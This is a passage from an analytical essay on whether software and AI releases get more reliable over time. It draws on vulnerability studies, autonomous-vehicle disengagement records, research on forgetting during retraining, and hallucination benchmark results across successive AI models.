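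Firefox also offers evidence on whether frequent releases are riskier. Its developers switched to releasing a new version about every six weeks, while OpenBSD's developers release one every six months. According to Shi and colleagues, Clark and others compared Firefox with and without the rapid schedule and found that rapid releases did not lead to a higher rate of vulnerabilities. This makes sense if faults come mainly from the amount of new or changed code. Splitting the same changes across more releases makes each release less likely to break something, but it also means users get more releases that might.

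### Thousands of Java projects

OpenBSD and Firefox are famous programs with committed developers, so they may not be typical. *Dismal Code* (Mitropoulos, Karakoidas and colleagues, 2013) examined a much broader sample of 115,214 versions of 17,505 Java projects. The researchers ran FindBugs, a tool that detects likely bugs without running the program, on every version.

Mitropoulos and colleagues found almost no relationship between how late a software version was released and how many bugs it had. On a scale from −1 (later versions always have fewer bugs) to 1 (they always have more), the correlations for nine categories of bugs were between −0.01 and 0.09. The count usually stayed the same from one version to the next, and when it changed, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

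Some individual projects had strong trends, but these also went in both directions, so generalizing from a few programs is risky. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reports that an earlier experiment by one of the researchers, with only four projects, found that security bugs increased over time. Edwards and Chen, who also studied four projects, found that new releases didn't always reduce the number of exploitable bugs.

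The Java study also has weaknesses. FindBugs raises false alarms, and a warning about confusing code doesn't mean the program will fail. Half of the projects had three versions or fewer, which is too few to establish a trend. The study also counted bugs without adjusting for program size, so a project that doubled in size and kept the same number of warnings would show no improvement. But it applied the same test to every version, which the studies of reported vulnerabilities can't do.

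According to the USENIX magazine ;login: (2018), researchers using similar tools found fewer common faults in the 2.6 versions of Linux than an earlier study had found in versions up to 2.4.1, although the number was still very high.

### The harder people look, the more they find

The main problem with measuring reliability by reported faults is that the number of reports depends on how hard people look. Suppose one release has 100 faults and its users find 20% of them, while the next has 80 faults and its users find 40%. Reports rise from 20 to 32 even though there are fewer faults. If users had lost interest and found only 10% of the faults in the new release, reports would have fallen by 60%, from 20 to 8, while the number of faults fell by only 20%.

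Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they couldn't correct for this, because vulnerability reports don't record how many people were searching, for how long or how skillfully. Changes in effort can be large. Wu reports that syzkaller, a program that bombards the Linux kernel with automatically generated inputs, uncovered 3,736 bugs in three years, although nearly half of the reports were duplicates. Bug reports would rise steeply when a tool like this came into use, even if the kernel were no buggier than before. The Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) points out that more users are also likely to report more faults, and that far more people run released kernels than unreleased ones.

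Recent releases also look better than they are because people have had less time to find their faults. *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average* (It's FOSS, 2026) describes an analysis in which bugs went unnoticed for an average of 1.4 years in graphics code and 4.2 years in drivers for CAN bus, a kind of network common in vehicles. Last month's release will therefore almost always have fewer known bugs than a five-year-old one.

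Corbet (2022), in *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history*, ran into this problem when asking whether Linux developers fix more bugs than they introduce. Developers are supposed to label each fix with the change that caused the bug, so Corbet could count the bugs each release had introduced and fixed. Releases old enough for most of their bugs to have surfaced had introduced about 1,200 to 1,400 each. From version 5.1 onward, fixes outnumbered new bugs, but the count of new bugs fell toward zero for the latest releases because many of their bugs had not yet surfaced.

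Corbet nevertheless thinks fixes probably began to outnumber new bugs around that time. If so, Linux has been getting better overall even though every release introduces more than a thousand bugs.

### What base rate to use

The chance that an update makes things worse depends on whether "worse" means that something broke or that the software became less reliable overall.

Almost any large update will break something. The lowest estimate of how often a repair does so comes from Linux, where 3.9% of regression repairs caused another known regression. If each repair independently has a 4% chance of causing a regression, an update with 50 repairs has an 87% chance of causing at least one. New features add to the risk, and in Linux, feature changes caused more regressions than repairs did.

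Well-maintained programs get worse overall much less often. In OpenBSD, the number of known vulnerabilities at launch rose in 3 out of 14 updates according to Ozment and Schechter's data, and Shi and colleagues found only one increase in density in more than 40. For a program like this, a reasonable starting estimate is that up to about one update in five makes it worse. This estimate is rough because it comes from a single project and is based on vulnerabilities, not failures in use. For a project chosen at random, the Java study gives little reason to expect the next version to have fewer bugs than the current one.

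These figures don't apply directly to retrained AI models. Programmers who update ordinary software leave most of the code alone, and unchanged code usually keeps working. At least 61% of the code in OpenBSD 3.7, for example, had not changed since version 2.3. Retraining, however, can change a model's behavior on any task, including ones the developer didn't mean to affect, and it doesn't consist of separate repairs that researchers can count. To find out how often new models are worse, researchers have to give the old and new versions the same tasks and compare the results.

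## Whether the assumptions hold for AI models

Growth models predict a falling failure rate because they assume that programmers work through a stock of faults, that repairs break nothing and that people keep using the program in the same way. The Linux and OpenBSD records show that ordinary software violates these assumptions fairly often, but programmers agree on what a fault or a repair is. It isn't clear that either word means the same thing for a trained AI model.

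### A model has no list of faults

When a payroll program prints a wrong total, a programmer can find and correct the line responsible and leave the rest alone. A language model has no such line, because it computes every word of every answer from the same billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The same arithmetic therefore produces a false answer about one king and a true answer about another.

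Researchers could instead define a fault as a group of inputs on which the AI model fails. The number of faults would then depend on how finely they divided the inputs, and a fault might disappear when a user rewords the question and come back when someone else asks it. N, the initial number of faults in Jelinski and Moranda's model, has no clear value here, and nobody can check whether the number remaining is falling.

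Unlike the model, the software around it, such as filters, search tools and permission checks, is ordinary code with ordinary faults. Pan and colleagues count tightening such controls as a repair, just like retraining. Programmers can therefore list and fix some of an AI product's faults, but they can't do this for many of its errors.

Bastani and Chen (1990), in *Assessment of the reliability of AI programs*, proposed a growth model for this kind of mixture. The AI programs of the time mostly searched for solutions using heuristics, or rules of thumb. Such a program can fail even if its code contains no mistakes, because a rule of thumb sometimes gives a bad answer. Bastani and Chen called these limitations intrinsic faults and added them to the Musa–Okumoto model. As Hong and colleagues describe it, failures come from two independent Poisson processes, one with a falling rate and one with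 a fixed rate. The two rates add up:

λ(t) = λ₀ / (λ₀θt + 1) + c

The first term is the Musa–Okumoto curve for ordinary bugs, and c is the constant rate of intrinsic failures. With the values used earlier (λ₀ = 0.1 and θ = 0.01) and c = 0.02, the program starts at 0.12 failures per hour. The rate falls to 0.07 after 1,000 hours and about 0.029 after 10,000, but never goes below 0.02. At 10,000 hours, about two-thirds of failures are intrinsic, so fixing every remaining bug would prevent only about a third.

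Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995), in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, worked this out for programs that plan under time pressure, such as one that plots an aircraft's route around enemy radar. They counted failures per mission and split the constant part in two. If λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are the chances per mission of a failure from a bug, from a heuristic and from a missed deadline, the chance of completing N missions without a failure is

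(1 − λ₁)ᴺ (1 − λ₂)ᴺ (1 − λ₃)ᴺ

Programmers reduce λ₁ by removing bugs during testing. Testers estimate the rates of heuristic failures and missed deadlines by counting them. If heuristic failures occur on missions 2, 8 and 25, the estimate of λ₂ is 3/25, or about one failure in eight missions. A faster computer would reduce the missed deadlines but not the heuristic failures. The floor is therefore constant only for a given method on a given machine, and a developer can lower it by changing either.

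Chen and colleagues also allowed for outputs that are neither right nor wrong. Experts score each poor plan between 0 and 1, and the system fails when the total exceeds a limit. This suits a chatbot's answers better than simply counting failures, although someone still has to assign the scores.

A floor on the failure rate doesn't cause reversals by itself, so they must have another cause. The sum of a falling rate and a constant one still falls, so in Bastani and Chen's model every release would be at least as good as the last, though the improvements would shrink.

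Language models may have an error floor of their own, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue. OpenAI's summary of their paper uses an analogy. An image classifier can learn to tell cats from dogs because the photos contain a pattern, but no classifier, however good, could learn to predict the pets' birthdays from the photos. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, has the same problem. Spelling follows patterns, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow, but a fact that appears only once in the text and can't be inferred from anything else is like the pet's birthday. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

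This floor limits how many questions a model can get right without looking things up, but the model can abstain instead of saying something false. OpenAI concludes that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are avoidable. Whether the failure rate has a floor therefore depends on whether "I don't know" counts as a failure.

### What self-driving cars show

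Among AI systems, researchers have applied growth models most directly to self-driving cars, because California made companies testing there publish how far their cars drove and how often they disengaged. A car disengages when it leaves autonomous mode because its software detects a problem or the safety driver decides to take over.

Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, used disengagement reports from Waymo, which had driven over 1.4 million miles in California, and Cruise, which had driven about 141,000. The Musa–Okumoto curve fitted both records well. Merkel then fitted the curve to the first two-thirds of the months and compared its forecast with the rest. The forecast was roughly right for both companies, though it predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise. This is better than one might expect,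 given how much the companies must have changed their cars.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes a harder test, in which eight growth models predicted, after each of 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months, how far the cars would drive before the next one. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Goel and Okumoto's model was too optimistic, and Musa and Okumoto's had the least bias. Recalibrating the models, by using the errors in past predictions to adjust new ones, removed most of the bias. The best final estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

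*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to four companies, covering December 2017 to November 2019. Pan and colleagues later analyzed the same records more simply, by estimating the average monthly change in disengagements per mile.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles driven | Disengagements per 1,000 miles, start to end (Hong and colleagues) | Monthly change (Pan and colleagues) |
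|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.71 million | about 0.1 to 0.05 | −2.1% (unclear) |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.28 million | about 0.2 to 0.05 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.19 million | about 10 to 0.1 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.10 million | about 0.6 throughout | +0.8% (unclear) |

The starting rate for Pony AI's large apparent improvement is uncertain, because all the disengagements in its first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little. Waymo's trend is also uncertain. Its monthly counts varied about twice as much as a Poisson process would predict, and Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error to account for this. The data are then compatible with anything from a 5% monthly fall to a 1% monthly rise. A steady fall of 2.1% a month would cut the rate by about 40% in two years, but even a change that large is hard to distinguish from no change with 224 events.

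So the rate clearly fell at two companies, may have fallen at another and showed no sign of falling at Zoox. This is decent evidence of improvement over time, but very little evidence about individual updates, because the reports count disengagements by date and not by software version. A smooth curve could fit the data even if several updates made the cars worse. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* also points out that if the latest change has greatly increased the failure rate, a growth model's forecast can't reflect this until the next failure.

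Disengagements are also an imperfect count of failures. Pan and colleagues point out that they leave out dangerous driving that the safety driver didn't interrupt. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists other influences that the reports don't record:

- Cars disengage less on highways than on crowded city streets.
- A company may be testing a finished system one month and a new component the next.
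- Drivers may intervene less as they come to trust the car, even if the software stays the same.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator. The count includes cases in which the software detected a problem and handed over control, which is the driving equivalent of abstention. A car that hands over control more readily may therefore be safer despite having a higher disengagement rate. Merkel warned that if regulators limited disengagements, companies might be tempted to tell their drivers not to intervene in marginal cases.

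Crashes would be a more meaningful measure, but they are rare and often another driver's fault. Merkel cites an earlier study of Waymo in which crashes rose in proportion to the distance driven, so the crash rate had not improved even though disengagements had become much rarer.

California has since changed its rules to focus reporting on measures such as system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that stakeholders wanted to report system failures instead of disengagements, to avoid overreporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety.

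### How a repair to one task damages another

Developers often correct a model by training it further on examples of the behavior they want. The training program moves each weight slightly in the direction calculated to reduce the error on those examples. The calculation doesn't account for tasks that aren't among the examples, even though the model uses the same weights for them.

A little calculus shows what happens to the other tasks. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients for tasks A and B, which are lists of how much the error on each task changes when each weight increases. One small training step of size η on task B changes the error on task A by about

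−η (g_A · g_B)

If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and training on B also improves A, but if they point in opposing directions, A gets worse. Growth models in effect assume that the product is always zero, so that a repair affects only the fault it was meant to fix.

In a simple example, a model has a single weight w, with error (w − 1)² on task A and (w − 2)² on task B. At w = 1 the model is perfect at A. Training on B alone moves w to 2, and the error on A rises from 0 to 1. Training on both tasks equally moves w to 1.5 and leaves an error of 0.25 on each. A model with billions of weights usually has some setting that does well on both, but training on B alone may not find it.

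Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities forgetting, and how bad it is depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and a reward makes the good ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on language models and on models that control robots. When both methods did about equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the old abilities much better.

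Their explanation is that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task have moved from its old ones. They measured this with KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly in style A 30% of the time, correctly in style B 1% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Training it to always answer correctly in style A, or always in style B, would give a perfect score. But the KL divergence from the old model would be ln(1/0.3), about 1.2, for style A and ln(1/0.01), about 4.6, for style B. Reinforcement learning will tend toward style A, because the model produces it 30 times as often and so is rewarded for it more. Supervised fine-tuning will move the model toward whichever style the training examples use.

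Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They tested the Llama and Qwen families of language models on following instructions, general knowledge and arithmetic. But they attribute the advantage to the training data. Reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, meaning answers the model has just generated. In their experiments, using such data mattered more than other features of the method, including an explicit penalty for moving away from the old model. Approximately on-policy data also helped, and it takes fewer resources to produce.

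These explanations may be compatible, since training a model on its own answers is one way to keep it close to where it started. But they have different implications for supervised training on somebody else's answers that barely changes the model's behavior. If forgetting depends on how far the model moves, such training should be fairly safe, and a developer could estimate the risk by measuring how far the model has moved on the new task. If forgetting also depends on the source of the data, that estimate could be too low. Under either explanation, reinforcement learning reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate it, so a developer who switches to it still can't assume that a repair has no side effects.

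Retraining a model repeatedly may not improve it steadily, even on a single task. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers retrained an image classifier while attacking it with altered images. A growth model tracked the discovery of defects better when it included information about the attacks and the training, but the classifier's accuracy could still fall and recover.

Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old tasks into the new training, but this only helps with the tasks they think to include. A model pretrained from scratch doesn't start from the old weights, so it has to learn everything again, including what its predecessor did well. Its developer may reuse most of the data and methods, but the model has no equivalent of the OpenBSD code that stayed the same for years.

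### Developers repair what they measure

A growth model assumes that someone notices each failure and tries to fix it. AI developers find most failures by running tests, so they may never fix one that the tests don't penalize. According to Kalai and colleagues, this is why hallucinations have persisted even though models have improved so much in other respects.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never lowers a model's score. OpenAI gives the example of a model that can only guess someone's birthday. A random guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so over 1,000 such questions a model that always guesses earns about 3 points and makes about 997 false statements, while one that always abstains makes none but earns nothing. A developer who picks the higher-scoring version will therefore pick the one that guesses, and will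 see the measured failure rate go down.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold t in the test's instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining if this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p − pt > t − pt, and the pt cancels to leave

p > t

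With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with 80% confidence in its answer should give it, because the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain.

This also makes the earlier comparison of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini easier to interpret. The older model, o4-mini, scored better on SimpleQA only if the penalty for a wrong answer was less than about 0.04 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 4%. It was therefore the better choice only for someone who wanted an answer even when it had about a 4% chance of being right.

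The derivation is hard to dispute, but the conclusions people draw from it are easier to question, because it assumes that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will still answer at a threshold of 75%, and will lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. OpenAI responds that matching confidence to accuracy, called calibration, takes much less computation than accuracy does. In its example, a small model that has learned no Māori can simply say so, while a model that has learned some has to work out how confident it is. This shows that calibration can be easy, but not that developers have achieved it.

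A heavy penalty for wrong answers can also make refusing to answer look better than it is. At 3 points per wrong answer, o4-mini would score 24 − 225 = −201 per hundred SimpleQA questions and its successor 22 − 78 = −56, while a model that refused every question would beat both with a score of zero. The comparison is a little unfair because the models were not told about a penalty and might have abstained more if they had been. Still, judging models only by this score could push developers toward models that users find useless.

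Developers evidently respond to more than the scoring of public tests, including customer complaints and their own internal tests. OpenAI argues that a good hallucination test has little effect when hundreds of accuracy tests reward guessing. But gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini, and was slightly less accurate, while those accuracy tests were still in use. Pressure from customers can also encourage guessing, since many users would rather get a confident answer than hear that the model doesn't know.

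The proposal is also easier to apply to a question about someone's birthday than to a request for a legal memo. A long answer can contain forty true claims, two false ones and a misleading summary, and someone has to decide how much to penalize it.

None of these objections shows that developers repair every kind of failure. If a test counts both false answers and abstentions as failures, an update can lower the measured failure rate by replacing 10 abstentions with 3 right answers and 7 false ones. Users may disagree about whether such an update is a repair, because some would rather get no answer than a false one.

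### Better models get harder work

The operational profile, or mix of use, also has to stay the same for a growth curve to hold. It probably won't, because people tend to give an improved model work that they wouldn't have trusted to the old one.

In a hypothetical example, a programmer gives a coding assistant 100 tasks a week. The old model fails on 5% of short tasks and 45% of long ones, while the new model fails on 2% and 30%.

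| | Short tasks | Long tasks | Failures per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90 (4.5 fail) | 10 (4.5 fail) | 9 |
| New model, same work | 90 (1.8 fail) | 10 (3 fail) | 4.8 |
| New model, harder work | 75 (1.5 fail) | 25 (7.5 fail) | 9 |

On the same work, the new model fails about half as often. But once the programmer raises the number of long tasks from 10 to 25 a week, the total number of failures is the same as before. The programmer may conclude that the model hasn't improved, even though it completes 17.5 long tasks a week instead of 5.5. The number of failures could also stay level if the programmer kept the same mix of tasks but handed over almost twice as many.

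Under some conditions, users will see the same failure rate however good the model becomes. Suppose a model's chance of failure is proportional to the length of the task, at 10% per hour, and people delegate any task with a failure chance below 30%. They will delegate tasks of up to 3 hours. If tasks of every length are equally common, the average failure rate will be 15%. If a new model halves the chance of failure on every task, people will delegate tasks of up to 6 hours, and the average failure rate will still be 15%. They will also delegate twice as many tasks, so they will see twice as many failures.

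Real users won't behave this neatly, and some will keep giving a better model the same work. But complaints, support tickets and failures per user are still poor evidence of whether a release is better, because they depend on both the model and what people ask of it.

The self-driving data probably contain this effect. Merkel thought companies had probably begun with a narrow range of conditions and later added bad weather, heavier traffic and poorer roads. If so, the disengagement rates understate how much the cars improved. But Waymo was also moving much of its road testing to Arizona, where companies didn't have to report disengagements, so the California figures could have changed for reasons unrelated to the cars.

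Regulators can also change the mix of use. In 2026, the California DMV banned Waymo's robotaxis from freeways after some of them drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). A ban like this can suddenly change a company's failures per mile even if its software stays the same.

Harder work also makes failures more difficult to model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that the formula (1 − p)ⁿ doesn't apply to longer jobs, because an agent remembers what it did earlier and builds on it, so one mistake can cause several more.

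Giving both releases the same tasks avoids this confusion, but a fixed set of tasks will gradually stop resembling what people do. Each release could look better than the last on tasks from three years ago and still disappoint people who use it for today's tasks.

### Growth of the whole development process

A defender of growth models could accept all this and reply that they should be applied to the development process rather than to a single AI model. Developers may throw away a model's weights, but they keep their tests, training data and what they have learned about training. When a model fails, they can write a new test, remove bad data or correct a reward that favored wrong answers. These repairs carry over to the next model, even if developers train it from scratch.

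Faults in this process are also much more like ordinary software faults. Developers can list a missing test or a badly designed reward, fix it and check that it stays fixed, so it is reasonable to expect fewer failures over time, as with a payroll program. The self-driving data offer some support, since the disengagement rate clearly fell at Cruise and Pony AI while their engineers kept changing the software. Pan and colleagues similarly treat retraining as a repair and recommend comparing failures before and after each change.

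This is probably the best case for applying growth models to AI, but it leads to a weaker prediction than the original growth models made. The process can improve while a particular AI model gets worse, because each training run uses new data and methods whose effects are partly unpredictable. Littlewood and Verrall's model, in which a repair can raise the failure rate, fits this better than Jelinski and Moranda's. The process can also acquire new faults, because a new training method may need rewards and tests that nobody has tried before, much as a new software feature needs new code.

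Forecasters also have far less data for AI models. The Waymo analysis used 528 disengagements to compare eight growth models and correct their biases, and it still couldn't show whether the latest change had made the cars worse. A forecaster who treats each AI release as one observation may have only a dozen, and perhaps fewer if the developer has changed its methods in the meantime. A curve fitted to so few points can support a forecast that failure rates will be lower in two years, but the margin of error for the next release will often be wide enough to include a rise.

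## Hallucination rates from release to release

Hallucination rates are among the best public evidence on how often AI models fail from release to release, because developers and outside testers have asked successive models the same questions. These rates have fallen a long way over the past two years, but they rose at many releases, including those of some of the most capable models.

### OpenAI's reversal in 2025

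In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, the successor to its reasoning model o1, along with a smaller model, o4-mini. Their system card gave results on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about people. The models answered from memory, without web search.

| Share of all questions | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
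| SimpleQA, right | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 44% | 51% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as the model it replaced. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, and therefore more correct ones and more false ones, but said more research was needed to understand the cause.

The figures fit this explanation, but they don't make o3 look much better. On PersonQA, o1 answered 63% of the questions and o3 answered 92%. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. The error rate among attempted questions also rose, from 25% (16 ÷ 63) for o1 to 36% (33 ÷ 92) for o3.

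o4-mini had a hallucination rate of 48% on PersonQA, compared with about 15% for o3-mini, the previous small model. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse than o1 because smaller models know less, but size doesn't explain why it did so much worse than o3-mini.

The GPT-5 models, released in August 2025, reversed the rise in hallucination rates. On SimpleQA, the large model improved much less than the small one. But OpenAI reported that, on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, the large model's share of false claims was 65% lower than o3's.

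OpenAI's two system cards also report different SimpleQA error rates for the same older models. The rate for o3 is 51% in the April card and 46% in the August card, and for o4-mini it is 79% and 75%. With 4,326 questions, chance alone would rarely move a rate by more than about 2 points between runs, so OpenAI had probably changed the version of the model, its settings or the grading. Small differences between cards are therefore hard to interpret. For example, gpt-5-thinking's 40% is only 4 points below o1's 44%, which is no larger than the gap between the two measurements of o4-mini.

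### A year of AA-Omniscience

OpenAI was testing its own models, so an outside record is useful. Artificial Analysis has run its AA-Omniscience test on most major models since November 2025. Besides the hallucination rate described earlier (wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly), it publishes an index, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

At the test's launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, and Jackson and colleagues found that only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record to 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The record was 33 by April 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra held it with 44. Artificial Analysis reports that in early November Gemini 4 Carbon had a score of 54 on a revised version of the test.

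This is strong evidence of progress over several releases. It doesn't show whether each release improved, because the record on an unchanged test stays the same when a developer releases a worse model. Progress looks much less even from one model to the next by the same developer.

The hallucination rate of Anthropic's Opus models rose, fell and rose again. It was 48% for Opus 4.1 in November 2025, 61% for Opus 4.6 and 36% for the next release, Opus 4.7. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) attributes the fall to the model answering fewer questions, since it attempted 70% of them, down from 82%, with unchanged accuracy. The rate rose to 50% with Opus 5 in the summer because the model answered more often when unsure, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

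The hallucination rate also rose in Fable, Anthropic's more expensive line, from 63.6% for Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1, which attempted more questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Accuracy rose too, from 65.4% to 67.2%, the highest of any model tested up to then.

OpenAI's hallucination rates were very high until September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) notes that accuracy also rose by 4 points, so the improvement didn't come only from refusing more questions.

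Google's models improved the most. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% even while it led the index, because it knew a lot and guessed at nearly everything else. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. (News coverage has credited Carbon with 4.2%, but that doesn't match Artificial Analysis' own figure for the model.)

### How many false answers users get

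A rise in this hallucination rate doesn't always mean that a model gives more false answers. Suppose a model gets 50 out of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 25. Its hallucination rate is 25 ÷ 50, or 50%. If its successor correctly answers 10 of the questions the first model abstained on, and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 25 ÷ 40, or 62.5%, even though the new model gives more correct answers and the same number of false ones.

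To see what users would get, it helps to work out wrong answers as a share of all questions. If A is the percentage right, W the percentage wrong, I the index and H the hallucination rate as a fraction, then

I = A − W

H = W / (100 − A)

Substituting A − I for W in the second equation and solving for A gives

A = (I + 100H) / (1 + H)

Opus 4.7 has an index of 26 and a rate of 36%, so A is 62 ÷ 1.36, or about 46%, and W is about 20%. The table below uses the same method for other models, except where Artificial Analysis published the accuracy. The last column leaves out abstentions and partly correct answers.

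| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of those clearly right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 46% |
| Opus 4.6 | 47% | 33% | 61% | 41% |
| Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 36% | 30% |
| Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 25% |
| Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 41% | 88% | 43% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (revised test) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

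Some of the reversals look quite different by these measures. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6, the hallucination rate rose by 13 points, but the share of questions answered wrongly rose by only about 2 points, and the answers the newer model gave were more likely to be right.

The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is harder to explain away because all three error measures went up. But it is small in practice. Fable 5.1 gave about 2 more wrong answers and about 2 more right answers per hundred questions. These cancel out in the index, so Artificial Analysis gave both models the same score.

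Fable 5's hallucination rate is nearly twice that of Opus 4.7. Yet per hundred questions, the two models give almost the same number of wrong answers, and Fable 5 gives about 20 more correct ones.

The fall in hallucination rate from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 reflects more than extra abstention. Opus 4.7 attempted 12 fewer answers per hundred questions. If it had abstained regardless of which answers were doubtful, it would have lost right and wrong answers in proportion, including about 7 right ones. It lost about 1 right answer at most and gave about 13 fewer wrong ones, so it must have become better at abstaining when its answer would have been wrong.

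Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is less impressive than it sounds. Its index was below the third-highest score, 46, so it got at most about 49% of the questions right, while Carbon got about 59%. Per hundred questions, Argon therefore gave at most 3 fewer wrong answers than Carbon and at least about 10 fewer right ones. A pharmacist might well accept that trade, but many other users would not.

### When the test changes and the model doesn't

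Comparing results from different months can be misleading even when the test's name hasn't changed. Artificial Analysis uses an AI model to grade the answers, and on August 6, 2026 it switched to a newer grader, GPT-5.6 Luna. It says the effect was small and most models moved by less than a point on its Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But that index combines many tests, so a large change in one hallucination rate could barely affect it.

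Fable 5 suggests that some rates did move a lot. The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 55% at its launch in June, and the September comparison with Fable 5.1 gave the same model 63.6%. Together with its launch index of 40, the June rate implies that Fable 5 got about 61% of questions right and 21% wrong. The September figures are 65% right and 22% wrong. So the share of wrong answers hardly changed, but Fable 5 got credit for more right answers, which made the denominator smaller:

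21.3 ÷ 38.7 = 55%

22.0 ÷ 34.6 = 64%

The new grader is the most likely cause, perhaps because it accepted answers that the old one had marked as partly correct. The rate rose by almost 9 points without a new release, which is about as large as the rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The rise between those two models doesn't depend on the change of grader, because Artificial Analysis published both of their rates together.

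The hallucination rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from different graders. Jackson and colleagues' results from April 2026 give GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20, which implies a hallucination rate of about 86%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 92% comes from September, after the grader changed. The increase of about 6 points could be a real regression or only an effect of the new grader.

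Comparisons became even harder in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis changed the questions, which lowered most models' scores. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. The company dropped easy questions, removed the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. It warns against comparing the new scores directly with the old ones.

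Dropping easy questions from a test lowers a model's scores. For example, a model that gets 50 out of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 20 has an accuracy of 50% and an index of (50 − 30) ÷ 100, or 20%. If the tester drops 30 of the questions it got right, its accuracy falls to 20 ÷ 70, or 29%, and its index falls to (20 − 30) ÷ 70, or −14%. Someone who saw only the two index scores might conclude that the model had become much worse, although its answers are the same.

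The hallucination rate, however, is 60% both times (30 ÷ 50), because its denominator excludes right answers. It is therefore less affected than the index when testers drop easy questions. The new and corrected questions could still move it in either direction, so a comparison across the two versions is convincing only if the difference is large, as it clearly is between Gemini 3 Pro's 88% and Carbon's 11%.

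Publishing some of the questions also creates a risk that developers will train new models on them, deliberately or not, making the models seem to know more than they do. At the launch of version 1.1, Artificial Analysis compared the scores of 86 models on its public and private questions and found an average difference of 0.2 points. The new public questions had just come out, so this mainly shows that the two sets are equally hard. If later models do much better on the public set than on the private one, memorization will be a likely reason.

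### Other tasks, other rankings

SimpleQA, PersonQA and AA-Omniscience test what a model can recall without looking anything up. Many people use AI for other tasks, such as summarizing a document or searching the web, and a model that does well on one may do badly on another.

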